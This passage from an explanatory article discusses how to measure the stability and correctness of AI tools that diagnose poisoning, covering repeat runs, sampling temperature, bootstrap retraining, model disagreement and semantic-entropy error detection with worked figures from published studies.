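A mixed overdose is even more dangerous. For example, a woman who has swallowed a packet of tablets containing both an opioid and paracetamol may arrive with pinpoint pupils and slow breathing. The tool's output is "opioid", every toxicologist would agree, and naloxone wakes her up. An evaluator who scored only the toxidrome would record a correct answer on a simple case, but she could die of liver failure several days later if nobody measures her paracetamol level.

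The test should therefore score what the tool recommends as well as the diagnosis it puts first. For a suspected overdose, evaluators could check whether the tool prompts the physician to measure paracetamol, and whether it mentions that a sample taken less than four hours after a single overdose cannot guide treatment. The test cases should include some patients with no symptoms, some who deny taking paracetamol, and some who took several drugs. They should also vary the time since the overdose, because a tool may do well once the liver is failing but badly while the antidote would still work.

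Rare diseases pose a similar problem outside toxicology. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compared two emergency triage tools for patients and found both weak at recognising TTP, a rare clotting disorder that can start with vague symptoms and is often fatal without treatment. The paper suggests large automated tests early in development to find broad problems with accuracy and under-triage, then simulated conversations closer to release to check whether a tool asks enough questions and copes with rare diseases. Clinicians would still have to review the results, because neither automated scores nor a language model acting as judge can replace them.

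Some easily confused poisonings are better handled without the tool. A paracetamol blood test is cheap and a missed overdose can be fatal, so a hospital can test every patient with a suspected overdose, whatever the software recommends. But it cannot give every such patient atropine, which can poison those who do not need it, so the tool's ability to tell insecticide poisoning from opioid poisoning still has to be tested.

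## Measuring whether a model's predictions are stable

Even the strongest models in *Humanity's First Exam* were inconsistent on easy questions, so evaluators have to measure stability as well as accuracy. They need four separate tests because a tool can pass one and fail another.

| Test | What evaluators change | What they keep the same | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | Case, wording, model, settings | Chance in how the model produces an answer |
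| Equivalent input | Wording, order, irrelevant details | Clinical facts, model, settings | Dependence on features of the text with no medical meaning |
| Retraining | The sample of training patients, or the random starting point | Test cases, training method | Dependence on which patients happened to be in the training data |
| New version, site or season | The software version, or the hospital or time of year | For a new version, the cases; for a new site or season, the model | Updates that change diagnoses; patterns that held only in the original setting |

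A hospital that buys a finished tool can run all of these except retraining, which requires the developer's data. It would have to ask the developer for those results.

### Counting changed answers

Suppose an evaluator runs the record of the man with the damp shirt and slow heart through a tool ten times. The tool answers "opioid" eight times and "cholinergic" twice. Ten runs make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The "opioid" answers form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 matching pairs, and the two "cholinergic" answers form one more. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that match:

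$$\frac{28 + 1}{45} = \frac{29}{45} \approx 0.64$$

The other 16 pairs disagree, so despite the 8 to 2 majority, two runs picked at random from the ten will differ 36% of the time. That is roughly how often a physician who ran this case twice would get two different diagnoses. Averaging this figure over all test cases gives the flip rate to expect between two runs. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) uses the same calculation to compare repeated trainings of a model.

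Entropy measures how widely the answers spread:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of runs that gave answer $k$. Entropy is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they split evenly between two diagnoses. It rises further as more diagnoses appear.

| Ten answers | Pairwise agreement | Pairs that differ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 opioid | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
| 8 opioid, 2 cholinergic | 0.64 | 36% | 0.72 |
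| 8 opioid, 1 cholinergic, 1 sedative | 0.62 | 38% | 0.92 |
| 5 opioid, 5 cholinergic | 0.44 | 56% | 1.00 |

Replacing one "cholinergic" answer with "sedative" hardly changes pairwise agreement but raises entropy a good deal. Entropy is therefore better for detecting scattered answers, but pairwise agreement is easier to explain to a physician.

Some studies instead report the share of cases with any disagreement between runs, which depends heavily on the number of runs. If a tool gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time, two runs will differ in 18% of cases, but ten runs will include a disagreement in 65%. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* reports this measure for a GPT model at one fixed setting. The model's answers varied in 23.6% of 2,258 cases over ten runs, and in 16.5% of a 400-case subset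 over five. The extra runs probably explain much of the gap.

A few runs can also miss rare changes in a tool's answer. Ten identical answers are compatible with a tool that gives a different answer in up to 26% of runs, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

### Running the same input again

Language models can change their answers to an identical question because they usually choose their words partly at random. At each step, the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score $z_i$, then converts the scores into probabilities:

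$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the sampling temperature. Suppose the model has an 80% probability of picking "opioid" and a 20% probability of picking "cholinergic" at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probabilities become 94% and 6%. At zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token, so the output is "opioid" every time.

The scores are the same at every temperature, but at a temperature of zero the minority answer never appears, even if the split is 51% to 49%. A tool can therefore give ten identical answers at zero even when the call is very close. Evaluators should test a tool at the temperature the hospital will use, and they can repeat the test at a higher one to find the close calls.

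In *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o four emergency cases, 250 times each at five temperatures. Every answer had to list exactly three diagnoses, so a perfectly repeatable model would have produced only three distinct diagnoses per case over the 250 runs. GPT-4o averaged 4.5 at temperature 0 and 26.25 at temperature 1.

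The model's first-choice diagnosis was correct in every run at temperature zero and in 89.4% of runs at temperature 1. Accuracy fell from 100% to 70.4% for an infection of the bile ducts but stayed at 100% throughout for carbon monoxide poisoning. Four cases and one older model can't show how common either pattern is, but they show that a single average for the effect of temperature would be misleading.

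#### What a temperature of zero does not fix

GPT-4o gave an average of 4.5 diagnoses, when perfect stability would have produced three, so some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* explains that several providers do not guarantee identical output at that setting. The study used 0.1 instead and found that diagnoses at 0.0 and 0.1 matched in 97.5% of 1,536 comparisons.

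In the student questionnaire study, the GPT model was inconsistent on 15.5% of the 400 cases at a temperature of zero and 16.5% at 0.1. A Gemini model was inconsistent on 1.0% and 0.8%. The model and prompt affected consistency far more than the choice between these two low temperatures.

Part of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Different chips and software versions can round the same calculation slightly differently, which is enough to change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Everything the model writes after that can also differ.

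In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026) tested six small medical models on 91 multiple-choice questions about hormone disorders in children. They then ran four of the models on a second computer, with the same questions and a temperature of zero. Accuracy changed by less than five percentage points, but the answers on the two computers matched for only 45% to 75% of the questions, depending on the model.

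D'Amario and colleagues attribute this to different versions of CUDA, the software that runs calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The two computers also had different chips, so the test can't separate the two possible causes. Either way, moving a tool to a new hospital server could change its diagnoses even if nobody has changed the model.

#### A larger test of repeated diagnosis

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance distinguishes repeatability, which is agreement under the same conditions, from reproducibility, which is agreement under different conditions chosen in advance. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applied both definitions to diagnosis by language models. The study used 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 90 real patients whose rare diseases earlier doctors had failed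 to diagnose. Three models answered every case 100 times with each of five prompts, giving 912,000 answers. The prompts asked for different styles of reasoning, such as working from probabilities or from the biology of the disease.

To compare free-text answers, the researchers converted each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. They then averaged the similarity of every pair of runs and rescaled the result:

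$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<s}\cos(e_r, e_s)\right)$$

$R$ is the number of runs and $e_r$ is the embedding of run $r$. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so unrelated answers still score 0.5. A second score used the entropy of the next-token probabilities to measure the model's uncertainty during generation.

Shyr and colleagues summarise their main result by saying that responses varied less on the rare-disease cases than on the exam questions. Their detailed results support only the narrower claim that scores changed less from one prompt to another on the rare diseases. A model that scored 0.7 with all five prompts would still give rather unsteady answers, even though its scores were very steady. The study therefore doesn't establish that models are more stable on hard cases.

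The similarity score also covers the whole answer, so two long descriptions of the same patient that differ only in the final word, "opioid" or "cholinergic", could score close to 1. The smallest of the three models, Llama 3.2-1B, gave the most similar answers across prompts. That could mean it was robust to the wording, or that it wrote generic text whatever the prompt.

Such scores are also hard to compare between studies. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, 62.6% of cases passed a consistency cut-off of 0.85 with one text-comparison program, and 73.9% passed with another. For poisoning, it is simpler to have the tool choose from a fixed list of classes and count how often the class changes.

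Evaluators should count flips in the recommended tests and antidotes as well as in the class, because a poisoning tool could answer "opioid" in every run but recommend a paracetamol test in only some of them. Laxman (2026), in *Stochastic Incompleteness*, had eight models summarise one heart-attack case 50 times each. Llama 4 Scout mentioned the blocked artery in only 22% of its summaries, although it identified the blockage when asked directly. A single case is weak evidence about how often this happens.

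### Rewording the case and changing the facts

No two physicians describe a patient in quite the same words. The equivalent-input test checks whether such differences affect the diagnosis.

In the main part of their study, D'Amario and colleagues set the temperature to zero and slightly reworded the instructions. The most accurate model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, answered 32 of the 91 questions correctly with each wording. But its answers matched on only 64% of the questions (a kappa of 0.55), so the rewording changed about 33 answers. Removing the letters A to E from the answer options lowered agreement to 48%, although accuracy barely changed.

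The order in which two explanations were shown also affected which one HuatuoGPT-o1-8B chose. The researchers took the 59 questions it answered wrongly and asked it to choose between its own explanation and the official one, showing them in both orders. For 19 questions, it chose the official explanation in one order but not the other. With the explanations it wrote under the second wording, this happened for 26.

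These models were weak. The best scored 35%, and guessing would have scored about 20%, so many of their answers were probably close to guesses, which change easily. Leading commercial models should be more stable, but a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers may well choose a small model. DeToxR, the Munich model for mixed overdoses, is smaller than HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, and its developers reported no test of this kind.

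D'Amario and colleagues had also planned to have GPT-4o mark the answers, but its marking was inconsistent, so three people marked them instead. Evaluators who use a language model to decide whether two diagnoses match need to test whether its verdicts are stable too. Otherwise, they may mistake changes in those verdicts for changes in the diagnostic tool's answers.

#### Typing errors and missing words

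Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring result with damaged text in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical language model, on judging the sentiment of tweets and sorting medical abstracts by disease. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about medical notes. The researchers added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike, or deleted words, each at three levels.

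They report that performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 scenarios (56%), and that it fell below half its original level in 15. The 270 scenarios are really 72 experiments, each counted three or four times because the researchers used several scores. The study also gives results for the 72, which show where the damage occurred:

| Change to the text | Experiments | Improved or nearly unchanged | Clearly worse | Below half the original score |
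|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 24 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 24 | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 24 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

These are average scores over many texts, so they don't show how many individual answers changed.

Deleting words also tests something different, because it removes information. If the deleted words are "pinpoint pupils", a good tool should become less sure of an opioid overdose. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, losing information raised the score. An abstract about gallbladder cancer had the reference label "digestive system disease", but the model first chose "neoplasm" (a tumour). When the researchers garbled words such as "cancer", the model switched to the reference label. Its first answer was reasonable, so the higher score mostly reflects a poorly chosen reference label.

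#### Harmless changes and meaningful ones

Evaluators therefore have to separate changes that should leave the diagnosis alone from changes that should affect it. For the unconscious man with pinpoint pupils and a syringe in his jacket, the list might include these:

| Change to the record | What should happen to the answer |
|---|---|
| "Breathing six times a minute" becomes "RR 6/min" | Nothing |
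| The history comes after the vital signs instead of before | Nothing |
| The record adds that the jacket is blue | Nothing |
| The pupils are large instead of pinpoint | An opioid alone becomes much less likely |
| The skin is wet and the heart slow | A cholinergic poison becomes more likely |
| The pupil size is missing | The class may stay the same, but confidence should fall |

This gives two error rates, the flip rate after harmless changes and the share of meaningful changes after which the tool wrongly keeps its answer. A program that prints "opioid" for every patient would have a flip rate of zero but would wrongly keep its answer after every meaningful change. Reporting only the flip rate would favor tools that ignore new information, which is dangerous when a patient's signs change from one minute to the next.

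Toxicologists should sort the changes into the two groups before the test, working separately and without seeing the tool's answers. Even an edit that looks like rewording, such as replacing "pinpoint" with "small", could give a toxicologist reason to doubt an opioid overdose. If the experts disagree about an edit, evaluators should leave it out of both error rates and report it separately.

Jarrett and colleagues also ran their four cases without the physical examination. Accuracy fell sharply for the bile duct infection, where the examination had included yellow skin and a tender abdomen, but hardly changed for carbon monoxide poisoning, where the examination had been almost normal. A changed answer is reasonable when the decisive findings have been removed, so it shouldn't count as instability.

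### Retraining the model on other patients

A model that learns from records also depends on which patients were in them. If a few hundred different people had been poisoned that year, the same developers using the same method would have built a somewhat different model. Riley, Pate and colleagues call these possible models a multiverse in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*. Developers can use a method called the bootstrap to simulate collecting their data again.

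Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, set out the procedure for a model that predicts a patient's risk:

1. Build the model from the records of $N$ patients and note the risk it predicts for each of them.
2. Draw a new sample of $N$ patients from the same records, returning each patient to the pool after every draw. Some patients will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
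3. Build a new model from this sample, repeating every step of the original method, including any automatic choice of variables or settings.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of each of the original $N$ patients.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
6. Store the results, so that each patient has one original prediction and 200 or more new ones.
7. Summarise how far the new predictions lie from the original.

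The main summary is a prediction instability plot. The horizontal axis shows each patient's original predicted risk, and the vertical axis shows the risks from all the new models, so each patient appears as a column of dots. The dots lie close to the diagonal if the model is stable and spread out if it isn't. The spread is greatest at the levels of risk where the predictions are least dependable.

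The mean absolute prediction error, or MAPE, puts a number on the spread for patient $i$:

$$\text{MAPE}_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left|\hat{p}_{bi} - \hat{p}_i\right|$$

$B$ is the number of new models, $\hat{p}_i$ is the original prediction and $\hat{p}_{bi}$ is the prediction from new model $b$. If the original model predicted a 30% risk and five new models predicted 10%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 55%, the differences would be 20, 5, 5, 10 and 25 percentage points, and the MAPE would be 13 points. The MAPE measures how far the new predictions are from the original on average. Despite the word "error", it doesn't use the patient's actual outcome.

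Riley and Collins tried this on data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of treatments for heart attack, in which about 7% of patients died within 30 days. All four models in the table used the same seven facts about each patient.

| Model | Training patients | Average MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40,830 | 0.27 points |
| Logistic regression | 300 | 3 points |
| Random forest, default settings | 752 | 4.7 points |
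| Random forest, shallow trees | 752 | 1.9 points |

The three-point figure understates how much predictions can vary for patients at higher risk, because most of these patients had a low risk that could not move far. With 300 training patients, the new models' predictions for someone with an original risk of 50% ranged from 10% to 80%. The two random forests, which combine many decision trees, used the same training patients and differed only in their settings. Checking stability can therefore help developers choose between methods.

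Riley and Collins recommend checking stability at four levels: the average risk, the whole distribution of risks, subgroups of patients, and individuals. Individual predictions need by far the most data. In one of their simulations, 385 patients were enough to estimate the average risk to within five percentage points. But even with 5,000, the prediction for a person with a true risk of 50% could be off by about ten points in either direction.

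For decisions, they suggest a classification instability index, the share of new models that put a patient on the opposite side of a treatment threshold from the original model. With a threshold of 20%, the patient in the MAPE example would have an index of 0.2, because one of the five new models gave a risk below 20%. The index compares each new model with the original, whereas the flip rate compares the new models with each other and would be 0.4 for this patient (four of the ten pairs).

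The bootstrap can't show what is missing from the original data. The Munich programs have no insecticide class, so 200 bootstrap versions of either would all give the man with the damp shirt some other diagnosis, possibly the same one every time. Retraining a large language model 200 times would be far too expensive, but should be practical for a smaller program such as ToxNet.

#### Why equally accurate models disagree about a patient

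Accuracy is an average, so two models can be equally accurate but right about different patients. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) shows this with five models for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, that all used the same six facts about the same 6,087 patients.

Three of the models had an AUC of 0.84, meaning each would rank a random patient with a clot above a random patient without one 84% of the time. For patient 195, these models estimated risks of 2.8%, 1.2% and 1.1%. The threshold for suspecting a clot was 2%, so this patient's care would have depended on which model the clinic used.

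AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so models with the same AUC can predict very different risks. The model that predicted a 2.8% risk for patient 195 put all 6,087 patients above the threshold. At that threshold it was no help in deciding whom to investigate, but this could not be seen from its AUC.

A large disagreement can also be harmless. One model put patient 1142's risk at 36% and another put it at 3%, but both figures are above the 2% threshold, so the decision would have been the same.

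Training the same method on the same patients can produce different models, because a neural network usually starts from random values and takes in the patients in random order. Miller and Blume trained models 100 times on simulated patients. When each version of a large neural network learned from a different sample of 500 patients, the predictions for patients with a true risk of 40% to 50% covered a range of 49 percentage points. The range was about 14 points when only the starting values and patient order changed. Those changes did not affect the predictions of logistic regression with a standard fitting method, which was about as accurate as the network, at roughly 73% to 74%.

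By these figures, random training choices have less than a third of the effect of drawing new patients, though Miller and Blume describe the two effects as comparable. The effect of training choices is still big enough to change a patient's treatment.

Developers can reduce this kind of instability. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) tested a training method that penalises unstable predictions. On one dataset, it cut the share of predictions that deviated significantly from the bootstrap median from 57.71% to 40.21%, with a similar AUC. Combining many bootstrap models into one left almost no such predictions.

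### New versions, hospitals and seasons

Suppliers update language models often and withdraw old versions. The eating-disorder study left two Claude configurations out of its temperature check because the exact versions it had used were no longer available. A hospital could have the same problem when it tries to work out why a diagnosis has changed.

To prepare for updates, a hospital can keep a fixed set of cases and store the current version's answers from several runs of each. It can then run the same cases on a new version and compare the answers case by case. Average accuracy can hide changes in individual cases. If the number of correct diagnoses rises from 90 to 92 out of 100, the update may have corrected two errors, or it may have corrected ten and introduced eight new ones. Physicians who had learned when to trust the old version would need to know about those eight. The comparison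 should also allow for ordinary variation between runs, since a tool whose answers change on 5% of cases even without an update will appear to change with every update.

Testing a tool at a new hospital or in a new season requires a different method because the patients are different people, so there are no pairs of answers to compare. Evaluators can instead compare accuracy for each class of poison, and calibration, which is how closely the tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Lerogeron and Schipper did something similar when they tested the Florida poison-centre model on patients in Lyon. Similar overall accuracy in two places is encouraging, but the tool can still do much worse on a poison that is common in only one of them.

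The mix of poisonings changes over the year. Faulty heaters cause carbon monoxide poisoning mainly in cold weather, and insecticide poisoning may rise when farmers spray their crops, so a one-month trial could miss either. The season may also be a valid clue for the tool to use. In the carbon monoxide case that Jarrett and colleagues used, the patient had a headache and mentioned wearing extra layers to keep warm in winter. Carbon monoxide should be a less likely cause of the same headache in July, though not an impossible one.

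### Reporting flips by difficulty and consequence

A single flip rate for all cases depends mostly on what share of them are simple. Suppose a tool changes its diagnosis on 1% of simple cases and 40% of hard ones. If 90% of the test cases are simple, the overall flip rate is 4.9%. If half are simple, it is 20.5%. The tool is the same in both tests, and a physician can't use either figure to judge how likely its diagnosis is to change for a particular patient.

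Evaluators should use the experts' answers to decide which cases are hard. If they instead called a case hard because the tool kept changing its answer, the tool would be unstable on hard cases by definition.

Flips also differ in what they do to the patient:

| Change between two runs | Likely effect on treatment |
|---|---|
| "Opioid" to "opioid overdose" | None |
| "Opioid" to "sedative" | The physician still supports breathing, but may delay naloxone |
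| "Opioid" to "cholinergic" | The physician considers atropine |
| "Opioid" to "not poisoned" | The physician may omit the antidote and the paracetamol test, and stop looking for a poison |

Pairwise agreement and entropy weight the last three changes equally. A more useful report would count the flips between each pair of diagnoses and give a separate rate for those that would change treatment. Similarly, Miller and Blume found that the neural network's predictions in the heart-attack data varied most for high-risk patients, but much of that variation didn't affect the decision because the treatment threshold was only about 7%.

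Splitting the results this way leaves few cases in each group, and the groups that matter most will often be the smallest. The rule of three applies to flips too. If none of 30 hard cases flips between "opioid" and "not poisoned", the flip rate for hard cases could still be as high as 10%, however many times evaluators repeat those 30.

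## Whether stable answers are correct answers

The argument for relying on a tool depends on consistency in hard cases being a sign of sound judgement. Frequent changes in a tool's answer to the same case do prove that it makes errors, but a tool can also give the same wrong answer every time.

### What a flip rate can prove

When every case has one right answer, each flip includes at least one error, as with the ten patients diagnosed twice. The flip rate $f$ therefore cannot be higher than the error rates of the two runs, $e_1$ and $e_2$, added together, so the average error rate is at least half the flip rate:

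$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \ge \frac{f}{2}$$

A flip rate of 20% means an average error rate of at least 10%, but a tool with a flip rate of zero could have any error rate.

The flip rate barely limits how high the error rate could be. If a tool chooses between only two diagnoses, one of the answers in every flip must be right, so with a 20% flip rate the average error rate can be at most 90%. With three or more diagnoses, both answers in a flip can be wrong, so the error rate could be as high as 100%.

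Running a case repeatedly also doesn't show which answer is right. If a tool answers "opioid" in 89% of runs and "cholinergic" in 11%, two runs will differ about 20% of the time (2 × 0.89 × 0.11). This flip rate is the same whichever answer is right, but the tool's error rate for that patient is 11% if he took an opioid and 89% if he breathed in insecticide.

With more than two runs, evaluators can set a slightly tighter lower limit on the error rate. At best the most common answer is right, so the error rate is at least the share of runs that gave a different answer. In the case of the man with the damp shirt, eight of the ten runs gave "opioid" and two gave "cholinergic", so the error rate is at least 20%.

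The same arithmetic applies to people. If two toxicologists disagree about 30% of their patients, their error rates must average at least 15%, however experienced they are.

All of this assumes that each case has a single right answer. If a man took both heroin and diazepam, and a tool answers "opioid" once and "sedative" the next time, both answers are partly right. For mixed overdoses, evaluators should treat the full combination of drugs as the correct answer.

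Tak, with its fixed rules, should never flip on identical signs, yet it was wrong in more than half of the hardest cases.

### How much a stable answer should count

Consistency could still be useful evidence without being proof. A physician can weigh it with a likelihood ratio, as the Florida program does with bedside signs:

$$LR = \frac{\text{share of right answers that are stable}}{\text{share of wrong answers that are stable}}$$

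Multiplying the odds that an answer is right by this ratio gives the odds once the physician knows that the answer is stable.

Suppose a tool is right on 95% of simple cases, or odds of 19 to 1. If 90% of its right answers are stable and 30% of its wrong ones are, right answers are three times as likely to be stable as wrong ones. The odds that a stable answer is right are then 57 to 1, or about 98%.

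Suppose the tool is right on 40% of hard cases, and 90% of its right answers are stable. Misleading signs often push it towards the same mistake, so 80% of its wrong answers are also stable. The ratio of these two rates is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, so knowing that an answer is stable raises the chance that it is right from 40% to only 43%.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why evaluators need to find out how often wrong answers are also consistent. The value of consistency depends on that rate, which may be very different for simple and hard cases.

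### A model that repeated its mistakes

*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) describes a model whose wrong answers became much more stable but no less wrong. The model, gpt-4o-mini, read symptom descriptions in Japanese and chose one of ten actions, from resting at home to calling an ambulance. Harada tested 24 pairings of an invented patient with a set of symptoms at each of three levels of urgency, running them repeatedly at temperatures of 1 and 0 with two styles of prompt.

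Agreement in the table is the average share of runs that gave the most common action. Each pair of figures covers the two prompts.

| Cases | Agreement at temperature 1 | Agreement at temperature 0 | Actions outside the acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.53 and 0.60 | 0.85 and 0.86 | None |
| Intermediate | 0.44 and 0.48 | 0.83 and 0.75 | None |
| Urgent | 0.44 and 0.46 | 0.91 and 0.93 | 99.7% to 100%, all not urgent enough |

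Harada writes that lowering the temperature to zero made the model "more stably wrong". In the urgent cases, the model moved between several inadequate actions at the higher temperature and usually settled on one of them at zero. For a sudden severe headache, a swollen face with throat discomfort, and bleeding that would not stop, it usually recommended self-care.

At a temperature of zero, agreement was higher for the urgent cases than for the other two groups. A hospital that used consistency to decide which answers to trust would have relied most on the answers for urgent cases, where mistakes are dangerous.

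The near-total failure rate is probably weak evidence about current tools, because the model was small and the urgent cases came from only six scenarios. Harada used published literature to decide which actions were acceptable, and did not ask clinicians to judge the cases. Eight of the ten actions were acceptable for mild cases, but only two were acceptable for most of the urgent cases.

The prompts also included instructions to behave as a layperson and avoid treatment advice, so the model may have been imitating someone who underestimates a bad headache. None of this affects the comparison between temperatures, because the prompts and cases were the same at both.

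The model's wording could also have misled a reader. It often indicated that the patient should act immediately but still recommended self-care. Requiring a fixed answer format generally improved agreement compared with free sampling but did not improve safety in the urgent cases.

### Why a model can be consistent about an ambiguous patient

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for consistent answers to unclear cases. If a patient reports only a fever, the cause could be flu, a cold or pneumonia, and a good measure of confidence should be low. But a model trained mostly on common diseases may answer "flu" nearly every time. The paper illustrates this with one example and does not measure how often it happens.

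Always giving the most likely diagnosis is not necessarily a fault. Suppose a patient's signs leave a 50% chance of an opioid, 30% of a sedative and 20% of a cholinergic poison. A tool that always answers "opioid" will be right for half of such patients and will never change its answer. A tool that picks each diagnosis in proportion to its probability will be right for only 38% (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), and two runs will differ 62% of the time. The consistent tool is right more often, but the physician can't tell from its answers that they are wrong for half of these patients.

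Ren and colleagues also tested whether consistency rises with accuracy as a model gets more information about a patient. They gave two models 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the information in each case. For GPT-4.1, they compared accuracy at each level with the share of runs that gave the most common diagnosis. The correlation was 0.83 for cases adapted from medical exams, 0.36 for doctor-patient dialogues and 0.11 for synthetic patients.

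Each correlation comes from only six points, so the two low ones are compatible with a strong link or none. Still, a hospital cannot assume from these results that a tool will become less consistent when it has too little information.

Other measures of confidence also have weaknesses. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity" with a confidence score of 0.754, based on the average probability of each token. The first token, "Ant", had a very low probability, but the rest of the phrase was almost certain once that token was chosen, which raised the average. Repeated runs might have revealed the uncertainty, because a different first token would have led to a different diagnosis.

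### When several models agree

A physician could ask several models instead of one model several times. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 300 patients from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists supplied the reference diagnoses, and three language models used a scale of 1 to 5 to score every answer against those diagnoses. Each model diagnosed each patient once, so the study measures agreement between models, not the stability of any one model.

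All ten models scored higher on average than the diagnoses the hospital's doctors had recorded on the ward. But the models tended to do well and badly on the same patients. The typical correlation between two models' scores was about 0.59, and it was generally higher for models from the same company. Agreement among the ten models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent opinions would be. Bassett and colleagues point out that the models can strongly agree on a wrong diagnosis.

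To check the cases that looked like shared mistakes, the researchers asked their most senior physicians to rediagnose the 20 patients on whom the models as a group disagreed most with the specialists. Nine of the ten models scored higher against these new diagnoses than the original specialists did. The models averaged 2.93 out of 5, only slightly below their usual average, and the specialists averaged 2.57.

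The senior physicians had seen the models' answers, which may have swayed them, and there were only 20 cases, all hand-picked. But the specialists probably made a good share of the apparent errors. Neither agreement among the models nor agreement between two specialists could show who was right. Given a score of 2.93, the models could also easily have been wrong together.

Models from different developers may make different mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined trivia and science questions that Qwen2.5-14B got wrong in the same way on every run. A Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of these questions. Shared mistakes may be more common in diagnosing poisoning, where there are few classes to choose from and the same misleading signs affect every model.

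### Variation as a warning of error

Unstable answers can help detect errors if they are more likely to be wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of asking a model the same question several times, usually ten, and grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "opioid overdose" and "the patient has taken too much of an opioid" would count as one. The entropy of the groups measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

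Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.79, so a wrong answer came with more variation than a right one 79% of the time. Entropy calculated from the exact wording had an AUC of 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from run to run, and they state that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

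#### A test on medical images

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 706 questions about X-rays, scans and other medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers then discarded the questions whose answers varied most and checked the accuracy of a separate, low-temperature answer to each remaining question.

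With the stricter of two cut-offs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but only 334 questions were left. GPT-4.1's rose from 54.8% to about 68% on 499 questions. (The published figure is 63.8%, but the results for the two image collections add up to 68.3%.)

Much of the improvement in accuracy came from dropping a difficult type of question. One collection had 125 questions in each of four categories: the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ shown and the abnormality. GPT-4o was right about only 13.6% of the abnormalities, and the filter removed all but 11 of those questions. Overall accuracy rose from 59% to 79%. If the filter had kept the same number of questions from each category but chosen them at random, accuracy would still have risen to about 73%. So roughly 14 of the 20 percentage points came from the changed mix of questions.

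The published figures also make it possible to calculate the likelihood ratio for passing the filter:

| Model and questions | Right answers that passed | Wrong answers that passed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all 706 | 70% | 23% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1, all 706 | 88% | 50% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o, 125 abnormalities | 4 of 17 | 7 of 108 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1, 125 abnormalities | 3 of 16 | 28 of 109 | 0.7 |

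Consistency was good evidence that an answer from GPT-4o was correct, but weaker evidence for GPT-4.1. On the abnormality questions, which are the closest to diagnosis, only three of GPT-4.1's 31 most consistent answers were correct. That sample is too small to show that its consistent answers to these questions were less accurate than its others, but a physician who trusted those 31 would usually have been misled.

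The cut-off was also fairly loose. Fifteen answers split 9 to 6 between two meanings would have passed it, so the table does not show how often perfectly consistent answers were right. At least one was wrong, since Wienholt and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o's answers had an entropy of zero but misidentified a type of scan.

#### Errors that do not vary

Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy on errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra runs. For one Llama model answering science questions, the AUC was 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for errors that did not, where guessing would give 0.5. This is almost inevitable, because a repeated error has an entropy of about zero and so looks at least as safe as any right answer.

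Among nine models of different sizes, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but they made repeated errors about as often as the smaller ones or slightly more often. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. If the same holds for diagnostic tools, variation between runs will reveal a smaller share of errors as the tools improve.

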